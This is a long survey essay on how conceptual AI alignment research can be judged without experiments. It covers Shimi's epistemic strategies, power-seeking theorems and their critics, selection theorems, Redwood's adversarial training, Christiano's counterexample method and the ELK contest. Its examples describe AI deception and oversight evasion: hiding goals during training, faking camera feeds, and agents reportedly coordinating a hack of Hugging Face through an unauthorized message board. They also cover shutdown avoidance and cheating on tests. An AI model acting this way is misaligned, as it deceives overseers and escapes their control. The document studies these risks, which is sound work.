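# Conceptual AI Alignment Research and How to Judge It Without Experiments

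## What conceptual alignment research is, and why experiments are said to fall short

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Researchers in the field worry most about systems so powerful that nobody could undo a failure. The usual example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. Conceptual alignment research is the part of the field that works mostly by argument, definition and proof. Adam Shimi, who wrote about its methods in 2021 and 2022 and ran an incubator for it at the company Conjecture, compared it to curing a disease that has not appeared yet. There are no patients to examine, no data to gather, and nothing to learn from trying out a drug. People work on the alignment version of this problem even though it can seem impossible, and it is not obvious how they or anyone else could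 tell whether they are making progress.

### Conceptual, applied and prosaic

Shimi (2021), in *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research*, divided the field into conceptual and applied research. He defined conceptual research as "deconfusion", which means making a muddled notion such as deception or power-seeking clear enough to reason with, together with the search for solutions to the problems this reveals. Applied research tests such ideas by experiment and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment questions. He thought the field needed both, because theory alone would tell people what they ought to do without giving them the means to do it in time, while experiments alone would let them build and inspect models with no principled idea of what to watch out for.

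Prosaic alignment research assumes that advanced AI will come from roughly today's machine-learning methods. It can also be conceptual, since "prosaic" describes the kind of AI a researcher expects and "conceptual" describes how the researcher studies it, but newcomers tend to hear the terms as opposites. Shimi's counterexample is Paul Christiano, who coined the term "prosaic alignment" and works within that assumption, yet whose work is mostly conceptual. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) asked where his institute's software experiments belonged, since they explored foundations outside current machine learning. He proposed a grid with prosaic versus novel AI on one axis and whiteboards versus code on the other. Shimi answered that his division sorts pieces of research, not people, so the experiments count as applied no matter how unusual the AI is.

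The line between conceptual and applied research is still not sharp. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested that "conceptual" might just mean talking openly about AGI, while "applied" means talking about existing algorithms and hoping the results scale. Shimi agreed that the clusters look like that but maintained that they differ in method. He then classified one of Byrnes's own pieces, about how the human brain acquires values, as "applied" because it adapts neuroscience, although that is quite different from running an experiment. Joe Carlsmith has since used the term "conceptual" more narrowly. *Can we safely automate alignment research?* reserves it for work that neither empirical feedback nor formal methods can check. Shimi counts a proof about idealized agents as conceptual research, whereas Carlsmith would presumably count only the question of whether the proof bears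 on any real system.

As far as Shimi knew in 2021, machine-learning conferences and journals almost never published conceptual alignment work, so researchers who did it went without the usual peer review.

### What "pre-paradigmatic" asserts

Alignment researchers often call their field pre-paradigmatic. The term goes back to Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, which described how sciences mature. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains, he thought a young science begins without consensus. Rival schools have different procedures, theories and even metaphysics, and they spend so much effort arguing over fundamentals that they make little progress together. Then one school solves a shared problem so impressively that it draws followers away from the others. Its solution becomes a paradigm in Kuhn's narrower sense, a model piece of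 work like Lavoisier's use of the chemical balance. Researchers draw on it for new puzzles, ways to attack them, and a standard for judging proposed answers. Kuhn called this puzzle-solving normal science.

Calling alignment pre-paradigmatic means, among other things, that the field has no agreed example of a good answer for judging new work. Shimi contrasted alignment with complexity theory, the study of how much time or memory computational problems require. A trained reader in that field can tell what kind of contribution a new paper makes without knowing who wrote it. The reader sees that it proves a lower bound, say, or presents an algorithm, and knows what such results are for. He thought readers of a new alignment post mostly rely on the author's name and a few keywords.

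People use the label loosely. A participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* saw no shared, precise model behind it, and suspected that most people who say it have not read Kuhn. Shimi, who had read him, complained that Kuhn allows a science only one paradigm at a time, when the history of science is full of useful parallel lines of research. One of Shimi's readers replied that Kuhn does describe rival schools in the period before a paradigm forms, and that alignment is in that period now. The philosopher K. Brad Wray (2021) also defends Kuhn, arguing that the one-theory rule applies to scientific specialties in their normal phases and that pluralist critics overcorrect. Both replies seem right as readings of Kuhn, but they don't settle whether rivalry between schools is valuable. Kuhn treats it as a handicap that a science outgrows, while Shimi wants alignment researchers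 to use it deliberately.

In *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025), Lee Sharkey argues that the label "pre-paradigmatic" doesn't fit a neighboring field, mechanistic interpretability, which studies the inner workings of neural networks. Sharkey argues that the field has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the tradition that models thought with networks of simple units. The field took from them the idea that a network represents things and can spread one representation over many neurons. It also took their methods. Interpretability researchers look for the inputs that most excite an artificial neuron, much as Hubel and Wiesel did with real neurons in 1959, and they disable parts of a model as neuroscientists burn or cool parts of a brain. The standard for what counts as a contribution carried over too. For example, neuroscientists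 reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in 2021.

Sharkey admits that the verdict is subjective, and that interpretability could fairly count as pre-paradigmatic when viewed as a branch of machine learning. One commenter guessed that people who call it "pre-paradigmatic" really mean that it has no *good* paradigm. Another wanted to keep some word for areas with no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that matter. The label therefore combines the claim that researchers share no framework with the claim that no available framework is adequate. Interpretability seems to have only the second problem. Conceptual alignment probably has both, since it would be hard to name a single parent field from which all its schools took their standards. The lack of an adequate framework is the more serious problem, because alignment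 researchers could all agree on a framework and still be wrong about AGI.

### Shimi's three claims

A field without its own standards might simply borrow those of science and engineering. Shimi's main argument of 2021 was that the borrowing is harder than it looks. Scientists, as he describes them, say something about the world and then check whether the world agrees. Engineers try the best fix they can think of, watch how it fails, and try another. Both need the thing itself in front of them. From this he drew three claims. The methods of science and engineering do not dominate other ways of producing knowledge in alignment. Because knowledge there is so hard to ground, researchers should use every way of producing it that they can find and get away with. And they should make each of these ways explicit and examine it, the borrowed ones included. (His term for a way of producing knowledge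 is an "epistemic strategy".)

Shimi wants people to take inspiration from both science and engineering, and he disowned an earlier draft's conclusion that they can do nothing for alignment. He objects to the belief that an experiment on a current model helps with alignment just because it is an experiment. He objects equally to critics who reject applied work solely because it uses current technology. Shimi admits that he himself would call conceptual work "real alignment research" in conversation, and only hours later realize that he did not believe the applied kind was fake.

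This middle position makes new work harder to judge. Someone who thinks that only experiments count has a simple rule for judging it, and so does someone who thinks that experiments on today's models are irrelevant. Shimi has no such rule, and must also ask whether each result, theoretical or experimental, carries over to systems that nobody has built.

### Six assumptions that usually go unnoticed

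*Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) explains why this carrying over is so doubtful by listing six assumptions that scientists and engineers can usually make without noticing. "Epistemological vigilance" is the habit of stating and questioning the assumptions behind one's notions, models and experiments. The phrase comes from the French philosopher of science Gaston Bachelard, and Shimi took it from a book by Pierre Bourdieu and two other sociologists. Sociologists need this habit because, for example, if they ask children to sort their play into three categories that the sociologists invented, they can easily mistake the result for proof that the categories are real. Much of Shimi's list concerns "optimization", by which he means an AI's ability to figure things out and change the world.

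Boundedness is the assumption that a problem has limits that can be estimated. Bridge designers, for example, know roughly what forces to expect. Cryptographers mostly assume an attacker whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, and an attacker without that limit could break the familiar building blocks of cryptography. Shimi could find no comparable limit on future AI except the laws of physics, which are too loose to be much use. Some fields do manage without bounds. Theorists of distributed computing, for example, prove results about networks where a message may take arbitrarily long to arrive. So a researcher can try to solve the unbounded problem, find a real bound, or enforce one, but Shimi rules out assuming a bound because it makes the proof work.

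In 2022, alignment researchers lacked the direct access to their subject that people who study fluids have. There was no AGI, nor any other system that could optimize the world as strongly as the ones they feared. A common response was to work on current systems and wait for the more powerful ones to arrive.

Waiting only makes sense if researchers can fail safely and try again. The Apollo program depended on this. Secondary engines blew up and metal sheets warped in simulated space conditions, and the engineers kept testing and fixing until things stopped breaking. A misdirected system powerful enough to remake the world might allow no second attempt, and in this respect alignment resembles preventing nuclear war. Shimi concludes that researchers must either solve the problem before running such a system or find guarantees that running it is safe, and he thinks finding those guarantees is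 almost as hard as solving the problem.

A system is ergodic, roughly, if following one history of it for long enough gives the same averages as surveying all its possible states at once. Shimi's relaxed ergodicity requires only that, for almost every path the system might take, averaging over what it could do now gives a good estimate of what it will do later. Gas in a box meets this condition. Strong optimization breaks this condition because it brings about outcomes that used to be extremely improbable, and an average taken beforehand gives those outcomes almost no weight. Investors face a similar problem when a single outlier matters more than everything that came before it.

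Closedness is the assumption that one can study a phenomenon by itself or in a simplified environment. It often fails in computer security. For example, an attacker can extract the secret from a theoretically sound cipher by measuring the processor's power consumption, which the formal model left out. Shimi expects a strong optimizer to exploit such details, so researchers who leave them out of a model may miss the problem they meant to study.

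The sixth assumption he calls Newtonian: push the system, and it responds in a straightforward, predictable way. Cancer researchers know how this goes wrong. Block some of the signaling pathways that a tumor relies on, and the cancer may adapt to use the rest. An AI with a goal of its own could likewise find a way around a correction, or behave well during training while hiding the goal from its developers. (Shimi was unhappy with the name "Newtonian" and asked readers for a better one.)

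These failures also make one another worse. If researchers cannot bound the damage, they cannot say how bad a failed first try would be, which undermines iteration. Without iteration, they have to think about dangerous systems before they have any, so they cannot wait for direct access. Side channels and systems that get around interventions create more ways for improbable outcomes to become likely, which weakens relaxed ergodicity. This does not prove the six assumptions false, and Shimi invites anyone who holds one of them to argue for it. In his appendix, he presents the stronger view, that all six fail by default, as Conjecture's position.

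### How unusual is alignment?

Shimi concedes that each assumption also fails in some other field, and that evolutionary biologists, geologists and archaeologists also lack direct access to what they study. He claims that only alignment loses all six assumptions at once. The historical sciences do show that people can build solid knowledge about events they cannot rerun. But past events leave traces, such as rocks, and rival theories about them can predict different finds at the next dig. A system that nobody has built has left no traces, so alignment researchers have to study existing systems that may turn out to be its predecessors.

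Eleni Angelou, who works in philosophy of science, doubts that alignment's situation is so unusual. In *There is no royal road to alignment*, she suggests that the problem feels unique to people inside it, much as everyone's own self feels unique until other people describe theirs. She argues that theory came first in most of the history of science, and that where it did not, people were doing engineering. But her best answer to how to speed up research is the obvious one, to build more models and test them, and she suspects that asking epistemology for help amounts to asking for a shortcut. Her point about theory seems right, but it does not remove the difficulty. A physicist who starts from theory can usually expect to test it later and survive if the test fails, while alignment researchers may not be able to. Angelou grants that AI safety is an extreme case, because its researchers cannot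 observe the technology they are trying to make safe.

A commenter on *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* disputed the premise about optimization instead, arguing that engineers have already optimized the world a great deal, so it is far from certain that a superintelligence could do things that people cannot. Another commenter replied that it would be enough for the system to work out, within a year or two, things that people might take a century to invent and learn to defend against. The disagreement depends on how large a lead such a system could gain, and neither side had evidence on that.

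### What the agents of 2026 change

Researchers now have much more to observe. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents at OpenAI used an unauthorized message board to coordinate a multi-day hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

This does the most to restore direct access. Researchers used to argue from first principles about whether AI agents would collude or pursue ends that their developers never set, and now they have cases to study. The access is still partial, because Shimi's argument concerns systems whose failures nobody could undo, and a failure that outsiders can investigate afterwards is milder.

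Iteration also becomes partly possible again, since OpenAI can learn from the failure and try something else. It is uncertain how long this will last. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is not sure that another warning this clear will come before it is too late, because later agents could cover their tracks better and companies could paper over the problem. She also gives a reason to keep doubting relaxed ergodicity. Six months earlier, the typical publicly documented case involved a single agent cheating on its own tests, and the attack was far more severe than she expected. A forecast based on the average of those earlier cases would have been badly wrong. But one surprise falls well short of demonstrating the mechanism Shimi had in mind.

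The incident gives little or no support to the other three assumptions. If anything, it counts against closedness, because an unsanctioned message board is a fairly plain example of a side channel. Evidence on the Newtonian assumption is missing. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks such investigations should establish, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address its causes. The incident also doesn't indicate where the capabilities of such agents might stop, so boundedness is as doubtful as it was in 2022.

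Even better access would not settle every dispute. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) describes researchers who draw opposite conclusions from the same curves of performance against model size. Those who think intelligence is a single capacity see progress toward AGI, while those who think it is many separate capacities see better scores on particular benchmarks. They also disagree about how to address risk. The first group looks for one general solution to alignment, and the second prefers a different remedy for each setting. Most of these researchers never state which view of intelligence they are assuming.

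## Epistemic strategies, and how they show where an argument can fail

Shimi proposes dealing with unstated assumptions by writing down how a piece of research produces knowledge. He compares a paper to a computer program that outputs knowledge. The epistemic strategy is the algorithm behind the program or, more abstractly, its design pattern, a plan that programmers reuse in many programs. Scientists use one such pattern when they check predictions against the world.

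In the *Epistemic Cookbook for Alignment* posts, Shimi takes specific alignment results, writes out the steps that lead to them, and asks how each step could fail. A critic can then challenge a particular step. Shimi had noticed that criticism of alignment research often stopped at calling the whole approach weird.

A strategy can also work in one field and fail in another. Physicists looking for the function behind some data often guess a boring one, such as a constant or an exponential. Shimi discusses this "dull function hypothesis" using a passage from the physicist A. Zee. The guess is usually right in physics, but it would usually be wrong about what a large neural network computes or how a society changes. Shimi concludes that physicists owe part of their success to easy circumstances, and he faults Karl Popper and other philosophers of science for seeking rules that hold everywhere.

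### Counting the goals that favor staying on

Shimi's main example is the claim that most goals give an AI reason to gain power or avoid shutdown. Nick Bostrom calls a general version of it the instrumental convergence thesis. For example, an AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi can't compute any more of them once someone switches it off. But the claim is about "most goals", and it isn't obvious how to count goals.

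*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines what it means for "most" goals to favor an action. It models the world as a finite set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a reward function, which gives each state a number. A goal's "orbit" is the set of all goals that result from permuting these numbers among the states. In the paper's sense, "most" goals favor an action over an alternative if, in every orbit, at least as many goals favor the action as favor the alternative.

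Suppose that shutting down leads to one end state, while staying on gives access to three others, and the agent can remain in any of the four forever. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, so only the end state matters. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The shutdown state gets the 4 in six of them, because the other three rewards can be arranged in six ways. In the remaining 18, the agent does best by staying on.

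The general proof starts with any arrangement in which shutdown is best and swaps shutdown's reward with that of one particular state on the other side. Staying on is now best, and different arrangements remain different after the swap, so at least as many goals favor staying on as favor shutdown. A single swap guarantees only that staying on is best in at least half of the orbit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* that more available swaps give a stronger result. In a slightly larger toy world with four places to settle, avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of every orbit, which matches 18 out of 24 arrangements. They add that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best for Pac-Man to die immediately, since a living player can reach many more end states.

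"Power" also has an exact definition here. Roughly, a state's power is how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many goals:

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the best total reward available from state s, R(s) is the reward for already being there, and E is the average over goals. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent cares about later rewards. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has power 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can stay or move to one neighbor and settle there has power 2/3, the expected value of the better of two draws. But seeking power in this sense isn't always optimal. Turner and colleagues constructed an environment where the more powerful option is best for only a third of randomly drawn goals.

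### The comparison with the simplex algorithm

Even if a majority of permuted goals favor staying on, we can't infer from that how likely people are to build an AI with such a goal. Shimi drew on theoretical computer science to explain what kind of knowledge the theorems do provide.

The simplex algorithm solves linear programming problems, such as finding the cheapest shipping schedule that meets every order. It runs fast in practice, although it provably takes exponentially long on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this gap with smoothed analysis. They added a little random noise to each input and averaged the running time over that noise. Even the worst of these averages was low. Shimi pictures a flat landscape where the slow inputs are a few high, very thin peaks, so a small nudge is enough to move off one.

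In Shimi's comparison, the peaks are the goals that give an AI no reason to seek power. Designers want to land on a peak, whereas users of the simplex algorithm want to avoid one. If the peaks are rare and thin, a designer who misses slightly gets a power-seeking AI. The theorems describe the shape of the landscape, and one infers from it that the problem is hard. Shimi says explicitly that neither Bostrom nor Turner claims to know how people will choose goals.

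This gave him two places to attack the argument. Designers may aim specifically at the peaks, or they may choose from a smaller set of goals in which the peaks are broader, such as slight variations on a sensible goal. The analogy is weakest when it comes to slight variations. Spielman and Teng's noise is small, but a permutation can make a large change, such as swapping the reward for curing a patient with the reward for killing one.

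### Where the critics attacked

Turner and colleagues concede part of this. Their count gives every permutation equal weight, although designers are more likely to specify some than others and usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that a goal without bad power-seeking incentives may still be hard to specify, and they say they have not proved that superintelligent AI will seek power. Turner later called the focus on optimal behavior misleading for alignment. His work with Tadepalli replaces optimality with "retargetability", which roughly means that the process that picks the agent's behavior can be redirected toward different outcomes. This covers some agents that settle for good enough outcomes and some that ordinary training produces.

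Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates the point about permutations with his own values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would be a robber, but it's implausible that he could easily have had those values. Adding blackmail and murder multiplies the permutations that favor crime without making him much more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, he argues, an AI that learns its values from reasonably good training isn't merely lucky if it accepts shutdown. His objection applies to both of Shimi's weak points, since training aims at certain goals and could hardly produce many of the others in the orbit.

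How much this helps depends on how reliably training produces the intended goals. Thorstad grants that it sometimes fails. For example, one agent that had learned to open chests with keys collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He thinks many such cases depend on very simple systems, and he reports that GPT-4o, asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research, refused for the right moral reasons. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence about its conduct. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face could probably also have explained why hacking is wrong. Their attack doesn't make the counting argument work either, because researchers now need to know what training produces, and they can't learn that by counting permutations.

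Thorstad's "Dreamland" objection targets the way the model divides the world into states, which Shimi's list left out. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state in the toy case with nine harmless ones, in which the agent counts sheep in nine different ways and can never leave. There are now 12 end states, and the best one is in Dreamland for three-quarters of the permutations. If the number of states is a good guide to behavior, designers can easily fix the problem by telling the AI about Dreamland. If a clever agent would treat the nine states as practically the same, the number of states is a bad guide. A defender could say that the futures open to a running AI differ in ways it would care about, while ways of counting sheep do not. That seems right, but it assumes something about the content of the AI's goals, which the theorems were meant to avoid.

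His other main objection concerns the step from shutdown to catastrophe. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad answers that finding something useful is different from pursuing it by any means. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states. A state that seeks power may still not destroy its competitors, because it cares at least a little about their people.

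Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, gives the argument more help than Thorstad does and still finds it weak. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires, so that what designers aim at doesn't matter. In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. Biases appear when there are more options or a series of choices. She leans toward acts with more certain results and toward choices that allow more choices later, and in many decisions toward keeping her current desires. (*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes this last kind of bias, because on its account an agent that drops a goal isn't thereby neglecting any goal it still has.)

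The bias toward more choices agrees with Turner's count, and it would make Sia avoid shutdown in the toy case. But it differs from a bias toward survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which gives her the same choice again if she lives. Most of her possible plans begin with pulling the trigger, so with random desires she will probably play. Gallow concludes that the biases are at best weak support for predicting catastrophe. One reply is that more control over the future is valuable for nearly all random desires about how the world ends up, so most agents would gather power early. That reply assumes a world where power gained early is useful later, but Gallow says he knows of no natural way to assign probabilities to the decisions Sia might face. In discussion of a draft, Gallow said that the step to object to was his probability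 distribution over desires, which Shimi had flagged.

Shimi's analysis had mixed success in finding the argument's weaknesses. It identified the choice of goals, which critics did attack, but Turner and colleagues had already conceded that weakness in their own paper, so it was easy to find. Shimi missed that the argument depends on how one counts states, and didn't cover the step from avoiding shutdown to disempowering humanity, which is probably where the argument is weakest.

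### Goodhart's law and the orthogonality thesis

Shimi made two more comparisons with computer science. One concerns Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what people want once someone optimizes it hard. For example, if you put on running shoes only to run, wearing them is a good measure of running until you start optimizing for putting them on. The law seems to assume a fixed objective, but people's values change. Shimi responds with the idea of a reduction. If solving problem A would also solve problem B, then proving B impossible proves A impossible too. Hitting a moving target sounds at least as hard as hitting a fixed one, so difficulties with fixed values should carry over to changing ones. He admits that people dispute which problem is harder. A method that could hit every moving target could also hit one that stayed still. But alignment needs a method only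 for the ways human values actually change. If they changed toward whatever the AI provided, the target might be easier to hit, though few people would be happy with that solution.

The orthogonality thesis is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Shimi compares it to the barriers around P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. When he was writing in 2021, complexity theorists had failed to answer that question for decades, but they had proved that certain techniques cannot answer it alone. One barrier concerns proofs that would still work if every program could consult an "oracle" that instantly answers some fixed kind of question. Some oracles make P and NP equal and others make them different, so no such proof can settle whether they are equal. Orthogonality similarly rules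 out arguments that a competent AI will understand what people want and will therefore do it. It still rules them out if there are exceptions at the margins, such as a goal too complicated for a stupid agent to have. Unlike the barriers in complexity theory, orthogonality is a philosophical thesis that nobody has proved. It is still a useful check on Thorstad, who moves rather quickly from language models' moral understanding to their good behavior. His argument avoids the orthogonality objection only where he relies on what training makes a model care about.

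### Selection theorems

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed looking for *selection theorems*, which are theorems about the kinds of agents that selection produces. The hypotheses are a selection pressure and a class of environments, and the conclusion is a condition that the selected agents must meet. The pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or neural network training, or an abstract criterion, such as never accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Wentworth's post also counts theorems that don't mention selection, such as those that state a property of "most" optimal solutions, so Turner's results plausibly qualify.

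A broad class of environments makes the theorem easier to prove, since it contains more situations in which the wrong kind of agent does badly. But it also makes the theorem harder to apply, because the real world must then contain all those situations.

The theorems that existed in 2021 yielded only behavioral constraints. Coherence theorems, for instance, show that an agent must act as if it maximized expected utility if no other strategy beats its own across the board, but they don't show what is going on inside the agent. Wentworth wanted structural constraints, such as a proof that the agent must contain a separate model of the world. Shimi saw that this would matter a lot to people without direct access to AGI, because they would know something about how it works before anyone built it. A structural theorem can probably hold only for most selected agents, since any selection mechanism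 will sometimes find an oddly built agent that performs just as well.

| Step | How it could break |
|---|---|
| Show that selection finds agents with the structure more easily | It easily finds many agents without the structure too |
| Show that most selected agents have the structure | There is no such majority |
| Show that random sampling tends to produce the structure | Real selection draws from a different set, or with different probabilities |
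| Check that the theorem's selection pressure exists in the real case | The real process differs in ways that change what it selects |
| Interpret the conclusion in the real world | Shimi had no method for checking this |

Researchers can test several of these breaks by experiment, for instance by training many small networks and looking for the structure. Many coherence theorems already fail to apply to humans, because they tacitly assume an agent with no internal state. Rohin Shah, one of Turner's coauthors, also argues that coherence theorems don't imply goal-directed behavior without a further assumption, such as that there is a resource, like money, that the agent doesn't value for its own sake. He doesn't expect anyone to derive catastrophe from intelligence alone, but thinks researchers could learn something about how AI systems will behave from theorems with realistic assumptions.

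Shimi thought most applications of theorems to the real world go wrong at the last step in the table. He had seen people interpret theorems this way and had done it himself, but he couldn't describe how to check the interpretation, so he left that as an open problem. Thorstad's complaint about shutdown and catastrophe concerns this step. Even if every proof in Turner's paper is correct, a reader still needs some way to decide how an end state in a finite model relates to the fate of humanity.

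### Redwood's experiments of 2021

Shimi also analyzed the strategy of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization that was running experiments in 2021 without knowing how AGI would work. He based his analysis on conversations with Redwood's Buck Shlegeris. Redwood started with a technique that might align a future AI and that researchers could already state as a machine-learning problem. It then replaced the parts that nobody could build yet.

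The technique was adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and an overseer judges the responses. Redwood tested it by trying to stop a language model from continuing stories with someone getting injured. Staff played the adversary and hired labelers the overseer. The team first had an ordinary model generate continuations and used a classifier to throw out the bad ones, rather than training a single model to avoid injuries from the start.

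Failure in such a setup can reveal a difficulty that more capable AI wouldn't remove. In debate, two AIs argue before a human judge. Researchers tested this technique with people in every role, found a dishonest strategy that honest debaters struggled to answer, and changed the rules to discourage it. Success is also useful because it gives the team practice building the part that works.

Shimi usually ended these analyses with the ways a strategy could fail, but he could hardly find any here. Even if the simplified problem was too hard or too easy, the team would still learn something and could adjust. This is a strength for a team that wants to build skill, but a defect if anyone treats the results as evidence that a technique will work on AGI, because a strategy in which every outcome is useful can't show that the technique is bad.

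The strategy can fail in places that Shimi set aside or didn't discuss. He left out the choice of technique, but a team can get very good at implementing a technique that will never work. One reader worried that researchers would keep trying variations on the same not-quite-right idea. The replacements can also mislead. Redwood's staff may have searched for bad inputs in ways that a strong AI adversary would not, in which case the team was learning to defend a model against people rather than against such an AI.

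## How theory can be judged without experiments

Writing out a research strategy shows where it could fail, but not whether the resulting theory is any good. That depends on the theory's validity, fit and relevance. Validity is whether the conclusions follow from the definitions and assumptions. Fit is whether the definitions describe any system that exists or that somebody might build. Relevance is whether knowing the theory's conclusions would help make such systems safe. A theory can do well on one and badly on another. Thorstad, for instance, doesn't dispute the proofs of the power-seeking theorems, but he uses his Dreamland case to challenge their fit and his point about robbing banks to challenge their relevance.

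### Searching for counterexamples

Paul Christiano described one way of judging theory in *My research methodology* (2021). He wants to avoid "egregious misalignment", meaning an AI that strategically deceives people and resists correction. Nobody knows how future neural networks will generalize, so he looks for a training algorithm that would avoid such misalignment however the facts turn out. He alternates between proposing an algorithm and telling a plausible story about how it fails.

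In Christiano's first example, an AI learns to predict what its cameras will show after each possible action. People rate the predicted videos, and the AI searches for plans that lead to highly rated ones. But the AI may understand the world better than the raters. It could find a plan that quietly gains influence and then feeds the cameras convincing fake scenes, which can look better than any real future. Christiano doesn't know if or when this would happen, but he rejects the algorithm because the failure is consistent with everything he knows about the world.

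The obvious fix is to give the raters AI assistants that can point out consequences they missed. In Christiano's story of how this could fail, training finds a model of the world through a search too large to split into pieces for the assistants. The model would then contain knowledge about events off camera, such as what code a computer is running, that nobody could extract. Another fix, imitative generalization, searches only among models that people can understand. Christiano imagines this failing with an AI that simulates atoms and predicts the camera data directly from the simulation. Adding facts about people and objects would complicate the model without improving its predictions, so training would favor leaving them out.

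That last story turned out to be inconsistent, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. Christiano breathed "a temporary sigh of relief" and then found that the problem returns if the AI's concepts are merely alien to people. So he tests the stories as well as the algorithms. When he has no new algorithm to try, he checks whether the old stories contradict anything he knows, and he may add an explicit assumption about the world that rules some of them out. The search can end with a precise algorithm that he can't break, which he would then implement and test, or with a general account of why alignment might be impossible. In 2021 he gave himself a 25–50% chance of finding a strategy that seems to work.

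One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that an algorithm works in every case, so the method is good at finding invalid arguments for safety. It is less useful for judging how much a failure matters. Rohin Shah asked how Christiano decides that a story is compelling enough to look for a new algorithm, and Christiano answered that he treats a story as plausible until someone proves it implausible. This standard could lead him to reject a method that would work on every system anyone ever builds. Theoretical computer scientists also look for worst cases, but they can specify theirs completely, for example by listing every edge of a graph, while a story about the world always leaves something out. Christiano replies that cryptographers also began with loose stories about how someone might learn your secret, and only gradually arrived at exact definitions.

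A failed search is also hard to interpret, because the algorithm may be safe or the people attacking it may have run out of ideas. One remedy is to bring in more people, as Christiano's organization, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), did in early 2022 with a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). ELK is the problem of training a model to answer straightforward questions honestly when it knows the answers. The worry is that training will instead produce a "human simulator", which gives the answer that a person looking at the data would believe.

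ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a hard case that every entry had to handle. One was that, after an AI had tampered with the cameras, no further action might ever reveal that anything was wrong. An entry could win a prize even if ARC found a counterexample that broke it. It earned $5,000 if ARC would need a new counterexample to break it. It could earn up to $50,000 if it was new to ARC and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Whenever ARC posted a new counterexample, later entries had to handle it too.

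ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that 25 people sent 30 distinct proposals in the first round, and eight of them shared $70,000. Over the whole contest, ARC received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, so nobody won the $50,000 prize. The results suggest that outsiders can learn this kind of research quickly enough to contribute. They are weaker evidence about the quality of the proposals, because ARC set the problem, wrote the counterexamples and judged the entries, under rules it admitted weren't fully precise. ARC also said that the situations it was worried about might never come up in practice, so it is unclear how relevant the proposals are.

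### Expert review

Funders can't usually wait for years of failed attacks, so they ask experts. In 2016 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy reviewed five recent results that MIRI considered its best. It recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers, alongside four technical advisers of its own: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. One staff member, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda.

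Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, divided the work roughly by the three questions. *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, the reply by Soares (2016), includes his email to MIRI. The outside reviewers would judge the argumentation, the novelty, the difficulty, and whether the results improved anyone's understanding of reasoning when there isn't time to deduce everything. The advisers would judge whether such results reduced the risk from AI.

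The review process worked well for checking validity. One of the papers was about predicting the results of computations that may take arbitrarily long to finish. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) records that an outside reviewer found gaps in the proof of a lemma that the main theorem relied on, and suspected that fixing them would take considerable effort. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called this result incorrect. He conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. The same reviewer asked why the paper ignored a standard forecasting method. Soares pointed to an example in the paper designed to make that method fail, and anyone with the background can check which of them is right.

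The estimates of difficulty were less helpful. One reviewer thought a postdoc or junior professor could replicate the results on delayed computations in a couple of weeks and write them up correctly in another month or two. Another thought any competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. For a different paper, about a logical system that reasons about itself, a reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to start. Open Philanthropy's summary was that its advisers saw the whole output as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years.

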